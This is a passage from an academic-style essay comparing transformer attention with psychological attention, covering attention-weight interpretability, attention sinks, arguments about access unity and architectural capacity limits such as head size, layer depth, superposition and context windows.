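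Attention weights can also mislead because, after a few layers, the vector at a position contains information from many earlier positions as well as from its own word. A head that puts most of its weight on the word "bank" may be retrieving information that an earlier layer moved there from the other end of the sentence.

Researchers were arguing about how to interpret attention weights before transformers became standard. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with one attention step near the end. They compared each word's weight with how sensitive the output was to that word and with how much the output changed when they deleted it. The rankings agreed only weakly. The correlation between weight and sensitivity averaged 0.37 on a set of film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.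 Agreement was much better in simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention step. This fits the point about "bank", since a recurrent network has already mixed neighbouring words together by the time it computes the weights.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction the same. In one hostile review, the network put a lot of weight on the word "waste", which seems a sensible explanation for its negative prediction. But they found weights that emphasised entirely different words, such as "was", and produced practically the same prediction.

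Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights at random and then run an automated search for very different ones, separately for each text, while leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged. The average film review in the set has 179 tokens, which gave the search 179 numbers to adjust to reach a single output, so it was likely to find some that worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights the network actually used can still be one explanation of its answer, even if other weights would give the same answer.

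They then managed to train whole networks to give similar predictions with different weights, though the weights differed less dramatically. To see whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they imposed each set on a simpler network that saw every word in isolation. On the film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights were clearly better than the alternatives on three of the four datasets and tied on the fourth, so the original weights did contain information about which words were important.

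After this exchange, attention weights remain useful clues to what influenced a model's output, but they don't measure that influence well. Neither side tested transformers, where the difficulties are greater because thousands of heads feed into one another. To find out whether a piece of content influenced a model, someone has to change or remove it and see what happens to the output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise says that people who use attention weights as explanations need to check them against the model's behaviour.

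### Attention sinks

The clearest examples of high weight without matching importance come from transformers. Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern. The paper studied models that process very long texts by keeping only the most recent part, which works badly if the opening tokens are discarded. Keeping the first four tokens was enough to restore performance, but keeping one or two was not.

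The usual explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1. If no token is relevant to a head, the head still has to put its weight somewhere, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the early tokens, which every later position can read, as a natural place for it. Suppose all three scores in the worked example were −5. No position matches, but softmax still gives each one a third of the weight. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 proposal to add a constant to the total before dividing. With a constant of 1, each weight is less than 0.01, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A head with ordinary softmax can get a similar effect by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

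*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account. Sinks appeared even in small models after effective training on enough data. They seemed to store surplus attention and may have contributed nothing to the mixture of values. When the researchers replaced softmax with an operation whose weights don't have to add up to 1, no sinks emerged in models with up to a billion learned parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax transformers need sinks for at least some tasks.

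*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that produce attention sinks in GPT-2, but found that other models have sinks while lacking one or another of those components. Sinks therefore apparently have no single mechanism. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that similar-looking sinks can result from different computations. Some researchers regard sinks in image-processing transformers as side effects, while others think they help to collect information from the whole image and pass it on. A heavily weighted position may thus contribute to the computation in some models and not in others, and the weights alone won't show whether it does.

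Sinks can be useful to a model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that many heads with strong sinks look redundant, but that removing the start token can seriously damage a model that has learned to rely on it. Developers who don't want sinks can train a model with gates that let a head turn down its own output, a method that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares with its own. The weight the first token receives therefore depends partly on how developers design the model, and has little to do with what the text is about.

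### How the two kinds of attention compare

Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, compare human attention with transformer attention. They count selection as a similarity, since softmax gives some positions more weight at the expense of others. They see differences in capacity, control and intention. People have to be selective partly because their processing capacity is limited, while a transformer with enough computing power can process all of its input in parallel.

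They say that people direct attention by their goals as well as being drawn to striking stimuli, while a transformer's attention weights depend entirely on data and past training. This needs qualifying, because although training fixes the matrices, the attention weights also depend on the current input, which may include an instruction such as "list only the dates". This can change the queries at later positions, and so change the information passed to those positions. The effect resembles control by a goal, except that the instruction is just more tokens, processed by the same arithmetic as the rest of the input.

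| | Psychological attention | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|
| What is selected | An object, place, feature or task | Token positions, which each head weights separately. The vector at a position may contain information from many earlier ones. |
| What is lost | The rest has less influence on thought and action, and people often can't report it. | No position leaves the sequence. Low weights reduce a position's share in one head's output, and averaging blurs the values together, but other heads and later layers can read the position again. |
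| Is there competition? | Usually, though psychologists disagree about whether scarce capacity is the reason. | Positions compete for weight within a head, because the weights add up to 1. Heads do not compete with one another. |
| Who or what controls it | The person's goals, and striking stimuli that can override them | Matrices that training has fixed, applied to the current input, including any instructions in it |
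| Link to report | Selection normally affects what people can report, but a blindsight patient can respond to a cue without being able to report it. | No fixed link. A high weight may make no difference to the output, and each token the model writes depends on many heads. |

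## How does the shared word mislead arguments about unity?

The word "attention" leads to at least four arguments about what an AI system can access. Their conclusions are that all the system's contents are accessible together, that its contents are split, that it has the same bottleneck as people, and that it has neither a bottleneck nor unity. Each argument starts from something roughly true about transformers or people, but also needs a premise that seems obvious only because "attention" has two meanings.

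Published authors assert several of these premises, but no one discussed below explicitly concludes that a model's contents are or aren't access-unified. The full arguments are therefore reconstructions and shouldn't be attributed to anyone named here.

### "Every token attends to every other token"

1. When a person attends to several things together, they become available together for report, reasoning and control.
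2. In a transformer, every token attends to every other token.
3. When tokens attend to one another, their contents become available together, as they do when a person attends to them.
4. Therefore a transformer's contents are access-unified.

Premise 2, a common description, isn't quite right for language models, because the causal mask stops each position from using anything after it. The argument could easily avoid this problem by relying only on the last position, where the model predicts the next token, because that position can draw on everything before it.

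The argument fails at premise 3, as an untrained transformer shows. Before training, its matrices contain random numbers, but the last position already draws on every earlier one. The output is gibberish, and the network can't report one thing in its input, let alone two together. A system can therefore have all these connections and still have no access to anything.

What a model learns to do depends on its training and may vary from one content to another. To report P and Q together, it has to retrieve both, keep them distinguishable and turn them into words. An attention head can lose the distinction when it mixes values. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two positions, whose values of 10 and 20 encode the colours of a square and a circle. The output is 15, and it would be the same if the colours were swapped, so later layers can't recover from this output which shape had which colour.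 Other heads may well preserve the pairing, but we can't infer that they do just from the fact that the model has attention.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also reject the step from attention to integration, but for a different reason. They assess AI systems against indicators drawn from many theories of consciousness, and say that attention gives transformers only "a superficial appearance of integration". Information flows one way through the layers, so the parts don't constrain one another. Mutual constraint may matter for the theories they consider, but access unity doesn't require it. If one-way processing brings P and Q to the last position in usable form, the model can report both.

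Chandaria and colleagues also describe evidence that models are more integrated than their architecture suggests. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed the activity of attention heads in several model families and found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, where the heads jointly carry information that can't be reduced to what each contributes. Untrained models had no such core, and disabling it in trained models harmed their performance disproportionately.

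This fits the point about training, but synergy is not the same as joint access, because contents can combine synergistically and become unavailable in the process. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. You need to know both positions to predict the light, so the information is in the pair and not in either switch alone. But someone who sees only the light can't tell where either switch is.

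Attention might unify contents in another sense, by binding features together. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes attention as reading and writing information according to its content, and interprets these operations as binding and unbinding. If so, attention may help a model keep "red" with "square" and "blue" with "circle". Like Treisman's theory of human attention, this interpretation leaves open whether the square and the circle can be reported together.

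### Ninety-six heads

1. Each focus of attention gives access to its own contents, separately from the others.
2. Each attention head in a transformer is a focus of attention.
3. A transformer has many heads.
4. Therefore its access is split among them.

Tait, Bensemann and Wang (2024), in *Is GPT-4 conscious?*, come close to asserting premise 2. They check GPT-4 against nine "building blocks" that they consider necessary for consciousness, including attention. They write that GPT-3's 96 heads let it attend to 96 parts of its environment, such as a prompt, at once, while people can attend to only two to four parts of theirs. They add that one can imagine how such a difference would change how consciousness shows in behaviour.

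Tait and colleagues don't conclude that access is split. They treat the number of heads as a measure of attention capacity, and they credit GPT-4 with attention as capable as a person's. (They still conclude that GPT-4 in its original form is not conscious, because it lacks two other building blocks: recurrent processing and the ability to perceive its own output.)

Their count is flawed even as a measure of capacity. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, not 96 in total. A head also doesn't correspond to one part of the prompt. In the worked example in the previous section, both heads drew on the same three positions. A hundred heads might all put most of their weight on the first token, or one head might spread its weight over a thousand tokens.

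The comparison with people also mixes two kinds of number. Two to four is an estimate of how much people can attend to, while 96 is a count of components, not a measure of capacity.

Even with a better count, premise 2 would fail, because a head isn't a separate point of access. The heads would split access only if their outputs went to different mechanisms of report and control, but all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream. If one head retrieves a name and another retrieves a date, later layers can use both to predict the next token.

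Premise 1 is doubtful too. Some viewers in the gorilla experiment kept separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes. They may have had to divide their attention, but someone who keeps two counts can still compare them or give both totals.

Zhao and colleagues write that the last step of multi-head attention integrates the heads' different "perspectives" into "a unified representation". The representation is unified in the sense that it is a single vector, which does not show that the heads unify access. A single vector can contain two contents, only one of which later layers can put into words. Later layers could also send some contents towards one kind of output and the rest towards another. That would be a genuine partition, but researchers would have to trace where the contents go to find it, rather than count heads.

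### Weights that add up to 1

1. In people, attention is the bottleneck on access, and giving more of it to one content leaves less for others.
2. Transformers have attention, and the weights in each head add up to 1, so giving more weight to one position leaves less for others.
3. A fixed total of weight limits how much content gets through, just as the human bottleneck does.
4. Therefore transformers have the human access bottleneck.

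The best support for this argument comes from Lindsay's *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (2020), which defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", whether in brains or machines. Lindsay says that the weights in early translation systems with attention need to represent relative importance because attention is a limited resource, and that softmax therefore makes them add up to 1.

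Sawant and Singh (2020), in *Understanding Attention*, adopt the same definition and look for a common framework for brains and machines. They propose that attention in general has two goals, to find the most salient inputs and to use limited resources efficiently "via the attentional bottleneck". Neither review claims that transformers have the human bottleneck on report, reasoning and control.

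Psychologists dispute premise 1, but the argument would fail at premise 3 even if they all accepted it. The weights are only shares, and the total of 1 is arbitrary. If training made all the values ten times larger, the effect would be the same as letting the weights add up to ten, but the head wouldn't have ten times the capacity.

Suppose one position encodes "red" as (1, 0) and another encodes "square" as (0, 1). If a head puts all its weight on "red", its output is (1, 0). If it divides its weight evenly, the output is (0.5, 0.5). Both contents are still present at half strength, and the next matrix can restore them by doubling every entry. By contrast, Sperling's observers could not recover letters that never entered memory.

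If both positions used the same entry instead, the average would blend their contents and later layers couldn't separate them. The weights add up to 1 in both cases, so whether later layers can recover both contents depends on whether the contents occupy separate parts of the vector. There must be some limit to how much a vector can hold, because it has a finite number of entries and computers store each one with finite precision, but that limit doesn't come from the rule that the weights add up to 1.

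Attention sinks also count against premise 3. If attention weight were the limit on access, it would be strange for so many heads to put so much of it on the first token.

Lindsay identifies a bottleneck in machine attention, but in the 2014 translation system. Its decoder received the source sentence only through a weighted average, which she calls the "context vector". She argues that a decoder can't reasonably take in the whole input, so something has to narrow it down. The vector is the bottleneck, and the weights only determine what goes into it. She thinks self-attention, which transformers use within a single text, has less in common with biological attention. In her view, it serves more to encode the text well than to select information for a task under limited resources.

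Her review also describes a 2014 system with a limit much more like a human one. It recognises objects in images through a series of glimpses, computing after each one where to look next. Each glimpse covers only a small patch, sharp in the centre and blurred at the edges, which restricts what comes in at one time. But the network also keeps a running record of what it has taken in, so two objects from separate glimpses might later be available together. We therefore can't infer how much the system can access from how much it takes in at once.

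### "It isn't really attention"

1. Transformer attention is not psychological attention.
2. A system can have an access bottleneck or access unity only if it has psychological attention.
3. Therefore transformers have no access bottleneck and no access unity.

Premise 1 has good support. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that transformer attention isn't what most cognitive neuroscientists would call attention, since it measures how strongly words relate to one another instead of adjusting processing according to expectations or volition. The article infers nothing about access bottlenecks from this. Zhao and colleagues come closer to the conclusion when they point out that a transformer can process its whole input in parallel.

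Premise 2 is the problem, because neither the definition of access unity nor the working test for an access bottleneck mentions attention. In a transformer, the bottleneck might be the size of a vector, the text the model writes or something that develops in training.

Taking in everything in parallel doesn't rule out a later bottleneck. In Broadbent's theory, the bottleneck comes after a large system that does this. So Zhao and colleagues may be right about how transformers take in their input, but that doesn't settle what transformers can access.

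*From cacophony to hierarchy* shows the risk of inferring from the design of attention that a system has no bottleneck. Judging by the architecture, Chandaria and colleagues find no competition for a limited-capacity resource and "no bottleneck forcing selection". They then qualify this because of evidence for the J-space, a set of internal representations that seems to have limited capacity. They warn that a system's functional organisation can't simply be inferred from its feedforward form. Researchers found the J-space by examining trained models, and debating whether transformers have real attention would not have revealed it.

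The conclusion's two claims, that a transformer has no bottleneck and that it has no access unity, also need separate support. A bottleneck can break access unity, so its absence removes one reason to doubt that the transformer's contents are unified. The claim that they are not unified would need a different reason, such as evidence of a partition.

### The case for kinship

Some researchers think the similarities between transformer attention and psychological attention matter more than the differences, and they have a good case.

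According to Lindsay, brains and artificial networks share the ability to change the flow of information as circumstances require. She finds the closest match in vision. When an animal attends to a location without moving its eyes, neurons that respond to that location typically fire 20–30% more. Some image-processing networks similarly multiply the activity for selected locations while the image stays the same, though most of her examples of such networks are not transformers.

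Her main doubt about self-attention is that it has no obvious top-down component, meaning that the decoder doesn't direct it. She suggests that its closest analogue in psychology may be priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". This objection is strongest against the encoder in the 2017 translation system, which processed the source sentence before the decoder produced any output.

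Many later language models have no separate encoder, and their queries depend on any instructions and on what the model has just written. This makes them much more like the 2014 decoder, so the resemblance to psychological attention may be stronger in today's models than in the one Lindsay described.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano also treats attention as something brains and AI have in common, calling it a crucial ingredient in consciousness and now in AI. In *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need*, he starts from the fact that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. He says that the visual system focuses on less than one in a million details at any moment, and that without this selectivity a brain would have to be the size of a house to be as intelligent.

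The argument from energy doesn't apply straightforwardly to transformer attention. Standard transformer attention computes a score for every position it can draw on, then multiplies each value by its weight, so a position with almost no weight takes as much computation as the one with the most. Transformer attention may make a model more capable, but it doesn't save computation by skipping low-weight positions.

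The case for kinship based on Graziano's attention schema theory doesn't depend on energy. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, much as it models the body to help control movement. The schema helps a person control their attention and work out what other people are attending to. On this theory, conscious experience also depends on what the schema contains.

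*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) argues that the mechanism of attention shouldn't matter to the theory. Whether neurons inhibit one another or attention heads compute weights, some features gain more influence over later processing, and so over behaviour. A system that can predict its own attention, or another system's, can therefore predict behaviour better.

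Several groups have tested the idea by building attention schemas into artificial networks. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) examines the predictions that attention without a schema still works but is harder to control, and that a schema helps an agent infer what others are attending to. It compares five ways of connecting attention to an internal controller. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) adds a schema to transformer models.

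Farrell and colleagues trained networks with transformer attention to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks had an extra module that predicted and adjusted their own attention. The researchers recorded the networks' attention patterns, scrambled half of them, and trained other networks to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones.

Networks with a schema were better at this, and their attention patterns were easier for others to classify. Pairs of agents with schemas also did better at painting a scene together, which required them to predict each other. Making a network more complex in other ways didn't produce the same improvement. So at least one principle from a theory of human attention seems useful in networks with transformer attention, though here the researchers had to add the schema themselves.

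How closely transformer attention is related to psychological attention also matters for assessments of AI consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of possible indicators of consciousness in AI systems. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues point out in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that one of them is "state-dependent attention", which comes from global workspace theory. Another, from attention schema theory, is a predictive model of attention that helps to control it.

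Language models arguably have state-dependent attention, since each new token can change what the next position draws on. It is less clear whether they model their own attention. Normandale and colleagues cite recent findings suggesting that large language models can monitor and adjust their attention during a task. Chandaria and colleagues find nothing in the architecture that models attention and feeds back to influence it. Both could be right if some language models develop such a mechanism in training.

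### What kinship would show about joint access

If the two kinds of attention do have the same basic function, then some of a model's contents have more influence than others, and the model's current state and instructions partly determine which. Anyone testing for access therefore has a reason to vary the questions.

But, as with the person reaching for one apple, selecting P over Q doesn't show whether there is room for both. State-dependent attention doesn't show this either, because a system might retrieve P, use it, and then retrieve Q without having the two available together.

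In Farrell and colleagues' experiments on attention schemas, the sorting tasks had networks make one choice at a time, either between a golf ball and a garbage truck or between a real pattern and a scrambled one. The painting task tested how well two agents worked together. Neither kind of task tested whether one agent could use two contents together, so improvement on them is not evidence of access unity.

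If a model did have an attention schema, the schema could also make the model's descriptions of its own attention unreliable. Normandale and colleagues describe the schema as an "abstract, fuzzy representation" of attention's most basic properties. A schema that simple might not represent the gaps in the model's attention, so the model might report having everything in view at once.

Normandale and colleagues propose checking self-reports of this kind by looking for an internal variable that seems to represent the model's attention, changing it, and seeing whether the model's priorities and reports both shift as predicted. If both do, that could show that the reports depend on a real self-model. To learn about access unity, researchers would also have to choose two contents that the model can report separately and ask it to report them together.

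## Does the architecture limit what can be accessed together in one forward pass?

If a model passes the two separate tests but fails the joint one, the cause might be its training, or it might be a limit in the architecture that no training could remove. Four features of a transformer seem able to impose such a limit: the fixed total of attention weight in each head, the small size of the heads, the size of the vector at one position, and the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The examples below use GPT-3's published dimensions and assume that it stores each number in 16 bits.

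### The fixed total of attention weight

A head's weights must add up to 1. This doesn't cap how much information the head can carry, but in long texts irrelevant positions take weight away from relevant ones. Suppose one relevant position has a score of *s* and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant position needs a score of about 7.6 to get half the weight in a text of 2,048 tokens, and about 11.5 in a text of 100,000.

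Training can make the differences between scores large enough to overcome this. If P and Q each score 15 in the longer text, each gets about 49% of the weight, and the other 99,998 positions share the rest. As with "red" and "square", the head can still retrieve both contents when each gets about half the weight, and other heads can retrieve whatever this one misses. So contents do compete within a head, as the third condition of the working test requires, but the first condition fails because they don't have to pass through that head.

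### The small size of each head

Each head in GPT-3 turns a token's vector of 12,288 entries into a query and a key of 128 entries each. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that when queries and keys have fewer entries than the text has tokens, there are inputs and patterns of attention weights for which no query and key matrices work. When they have at least as many entries as there are tokens, then for any pattern of positive weights, some choice of matrices produces it, provided no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

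Their example has two positions, whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The query at the second position is always 0, because 0 multiplied by any learned weight is 0. Both of its scores are therefore 0, so the second position must divide its attention equally between the two positions, and no amount of training could produce a split of 75% and 25%.

The practical effect was small in BERT-large, a 24-layer transformer trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens. With 8 heads, each head's vectors had 128 entries, just enough to avoid the bottleneck. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared this with versions with 16 and 32 smaller heads and the same total number of parameters. Scores on a question-answering test fell from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32.

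*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) found a much larger effect on in-context regression, a task in which a model sees example inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. Across a range of model sizes, transformers failed unless their heads were nearly as large as the inputs. A small head can't compute the dot product of two full input vectors, which is a natural way to compare them.

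These results limit which positions a head can pick out and how finely it can compare them, but not how many contents it can retrieve. Even the head that can only weight two positions equally still draws on both.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, come closer to showing a limit on quantity. In one of their tasks, each position holds some data and a list of *q* positions anywhere in the text, and must output the average of the data at those positions. They prove that a single head can do this if its size is somewhat larger than *q*, but can't do it accurately if its size multiplied by its numerical precision is below some fixed fraction of *q*. The proof treats the query as a message that specifies which positions to read, and a short message can't specify a long list of arbitrary positions.

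The theorem doesn't specify the fraction, so we can't calculate how many positions a head with 128 entries could handle. It also covers only one head in one layer, while a full model could split the list across several heads.

### What one layer can't do

The best-known result about whole layers concerns questions that take two steps to answer. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. They call this function composition, because the answer to one lookup is the input to the next.

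A single layer has trouble because both lookups have to happen at once. The query at "John" can find his mother, Helen, but the layer can't use that result to look up her profession. Peng and colleagues imagine three people, in which Xavier knows the question, Grace knows the mothers and Faye knows the professions. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, so she has to send him the entire list.

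If there are *n* people and *n* possible professions, the list takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. A layer with *H* heads, each producing *d* numbers of *p* bits, can carry only *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from Faye's part of the prompt. If the list needs more bits than that, the layer must sometimes be wrong. If the list needs twice as many bits as the layer can carry, and the professions are random, the layer gets at least one question in six wrong.

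For a layer of GPT-3's size, the formula gives about 198,000 bits, enough for a list of roughly 14,000 people. GPT-3's context holds only 2,048 tokens, so a list long enough for the theorem to apply would not fit. The real limit is probably lower, because the proof lets Faye use the best possible code, while a head can only send a weighted average, which Peng and colleagues call a very poor way to encode the information.

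A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer brings "Helen" to the position that needs it, and the second uses "Helen" in its query to find "doctor". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for multiple layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) notes that most such bounds are for single-layer models.

A longer chain of lookups needs more layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that for any fixed number of layers *L*, there is a chain of lookups that a small transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do but one with *L* layers can't, unless the *L*-layer model grows much larger as the prompt gets longer. Their proof relies on the causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones. The prompt gives the lookups in the reverse of the order in which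 the model needs them, so the input to each lookup depends on later text that the earlier positions can't use.

This was the first such result for multi-layer transformers that didn't assume an unproven conjecture, but it's far from applying to real models. With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem applies only if the product of the number of heads, their size and their precision is about 1.06 or less. For GPT-3, that product is about 197,000.

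Sanford and colleagues found a different weakness in single layers. An attention head using vectors with only three entries can check, for every number in a list, whether another number can be added to it to give a sum divisible by a given value. A single layer can't check for two other numbers that do this unless its size grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. The difficulty is in searching for the three numbers, not in combining them, because each number in a list of 2,048 has about two million pairs of possible partners.

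The search is easier if two of the three numbers are always neighbours, because one layer can add up the neighbours and a second can look for a match. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models connect a subject, verb and object in this way, joining two of them before adding the third. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that the general search for triples is also hard for deeper transformers.

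Limits on depth and search are limits on computation. They would prevent a model from doing some things with a conjunction even if the conjunction was available for report. For example, a model can run out of layers while reasoning from P alone, if the reasoning takes enough steps, but it may have no trouble reporting P and Q together.

### Where P and Q come together

Suppose a prompt begins with "Ana lives in Lima" (P), followed by a page about something else and then "Ben lives in Oslo" (Q). It ends with a yes-or-no question about whether Ana and Ben live in the same city. The model can answer in a single token, but it needs both P and Q to answer correctly without guessing.

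Suppose "Lima" is at position 4, "Oslo" is at position 504 and the prompt ends at position 520. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 4 contains nothing about Ben in any layer. Position 504 can draw on position 4, but the question comes later, so the model may not have copied Ana's city there. Position 520 can draw on both.

Here is one way the model could answer:

1. Early heads add "Ana" to the vector at "Lima" and "Ben" to the vector at "Oslo".
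2. Other heads bring the two names in the question to position 520.
3. Heads at position 520 use those names to find the matching cities, and copy both into its vector.
4. A feed-forward network compares the cities and raises the score for "no".

A trained model might work differently, for example by retrieving Lima at the word "Ana" in the question. Whatever the method, enough information about both cities has to reach the final position, because the model computes the next token's scores there.

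The model answers from the final position, so whether P and Q are access-unified in this forward pass depends on what that position can retrieve and use, even if the model stores them hundreds of positions apart. A researcher who examined only position 4 would find P without Q, and might mistake this for evidence that the model's access is split.

If the question came first, position 504 could retrieve Ana's city and compare the two cities. The final position might then receive only the result, "different cities", and still produce the correct answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the final vector contained both facts. The two facts could still be access-unified, because the final position could have retrieved them for a different question.

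### How much one vector can hold

The vector at the final position is the most serious candidate for a bottleneck in the architecture. After the last layer, the scores for the next token depend only on this vector. In GPT-3, the vector has 12,288 entries, or about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per entry, while a full context window has 2,048 such vectors in every layer. So there is much more information before this point than can get through it.

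A vector can hold more features than it has entries, so the number of entries isn't a limit on the number of contents. A feature here is anything the model represents, such as "this is a city" or "the text is in French", and each one corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement superposition. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks learn it when features are rarely active at the same time.

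Three features can share a vector with two entries if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), like evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. To check for a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the results are 1 for the first and −0.5 for the others, so it's easy to tell which one is present. If the second and third are active, the vector is (−1, 0) and the results are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so each active feature gives half the result it would give alone.

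But if all three are active, the vector is (0, 0), the same as if none were. The vector can therefore represent any one or two of the features together, but not all three. This is the pattern in the bottleneck argument, though the vector has no slots and nothing selects which features are represented.

Larger vectors can hold many more features at once. Suppose features have random directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and all the active ones are equally strong. With 100 active, the interference when reading any one of them is typically about 9% of its strength. With about 3,000, it's about 50%, and reading becomes unreliable. Real models don't choose directions at random, and they also need room for things like grammar, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the scale.

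For a one-token answer, the final vector arguably meets all four conditions of the working test. Contents must pass through it, it holds less than the context window, active features interfere with one another, and the model uses it for whatever it writes next, be it a report, a step of reasoning or a command to another program. But it seems to have far more room than two ordinary facts need, so its size is unlikely to explain a model's failure to combine Lima and Oslo. Training might leave much less usable room than the architecture allows, and the evidence for a J-space bears on that possibility.

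Longer answers reduce how much one vector has to hold. Each new token has its own position, where the model can read the stored keys and values again, so a model listing two codes doesn't need to hold every digit of both in one vector. Only the contents that affect the same token have to fit in one vector.

### The context window

GPT-3 has a context window of 2,048 tokens, while some later models accept a million or more. With standard attention, the final position can draw on any earlier position in the window. The forward pass can't access text outside the window, so this limit doesn't separate the contents that the pass can access from each other.

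The context window looks more like a bottleneck in a larger system, such as a model that can open files. Suppose P and Q are documents of 1,500 tokens each and the window holds 2,048. The system can open either document and answer questions about it, but it can't fit the full text of both in the window at once. Whether an unopened file counts as accessible is as debatable as it was for Sperling's uncued rows. If it does count, access unity breaks down here in just the way Bayne and Chalmers describe.

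A model can also access some contents that are not in its context window. It can report that Paris is the capital of France without reading this in the prompt, because it learned the fact in training. The window is therefore a bottleneck only for contents that have to come from outside the model.

Two contents can also both fit in the window without much information from them reaching the end of the text. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) analyses an idealised class of transformers in which later positions can attend freely to earlier ones. Under certain restrictions on how the model handles position, everything computed in the second half of a text depends on only a small amount of information from the first half. That amount grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles it. For example,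 these models can't copy arbitrary strings. The result doesn't cover every transformer, but it shows that a model can be able to read every position and still use very little of the information there.

### Designs with a narrow store

Some other designs, such as Google DeepMind's Perceiver (2021), do use attention to feed a store that is small by design. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and having each attend to every other would take a lot of computation. The Perceiver instead uses attention to copy information from the pixels into 512 vectors, and does most of its processing on those. Information from the image can affect the output only through these vectors.

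This is close to an access bottleneck, but the original Perceiver could attend to the image several times while processing the 512 vectors, and so take in information missed earlier. The number and size of the vectors limit how much it can hold at once. The same attention operation with 50,000 vectors would impose no comparable limit.

Shared-workspace networks, which Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues introduced in the same year, imitate global workspace theory more directly. Specialised modules compete to write to a few memory slots, attention determines which ones succeed, and all the modules can then read the slots. If two contents together need more slots than the workspace has, they can't be broadcast at the same time. But each module also keeps its own state, and if that state can affect the output directly, a content may bypass the workspace.

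Sparse attention instead limits which earlier positions a transformer can use. In DeepSeek's V3.2 models, from 2025, a small extra network scores the earlier positions, and the attention heads use only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The rest get no weight, so this selection resembles Broadbent's filter more than ordinary softmax does. But the model makes a new selection in each layer and for each new token. Two short facts take up only a few of the 2,048 positions, and even a long passage may need only a few if earlier layers have summarised it at certain positions.

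The limit is stricter in models with a fixed-size state, such as Mamba. These models update the state after each token and don't keep keys and values for every earlier position, so anything they use from earlier text must still be in the state. Sanford and colleagues proved that to do their averaging task, a recurrent network needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the input's length, because it can't go back to the positions on the list.

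How this affects unity depends on whether the question comes before or after the text. If it comes after, the model has already lost some details and can't access them even separately. If it comes before, the model could keep P when asked about P and Q when asked about Q, but not have room for both. P and Q would then be accessible separately but not together.

Hybrid models combine fixed-size states with some layers of ordinary attention. Those layers give earlier contents another route to the final position, so they no longer have to pass through the state. Adding attention removes a bottleneck here, as it did in the translation systems of 2014.

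### Is there a limited-capacity workspace?

Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness have also asked whether these systems have a workspace of limited capacity, because many versions of global workspace theory require one. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) made such a workspace one of their indicators of consciousness. They found only a weak case that transformer-based language models had any of the indicators drawn from the theory. The later journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents indicators as evidence that can inform our confidence that a system is conscious, so a missing indicator lowers that confidence but does not rule consciousness out.

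Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about capacity. They treat the residual stream as the best candidate for a workspace in a transformer because all the layers share it. But they rate the evidence for limited capacity "weak", with high confidence, because nothing in the architecture admits a set number of items and keeps out the rest. They don't count running out of context window as limited capacity, because it isn't a policy about what enters the workspace.

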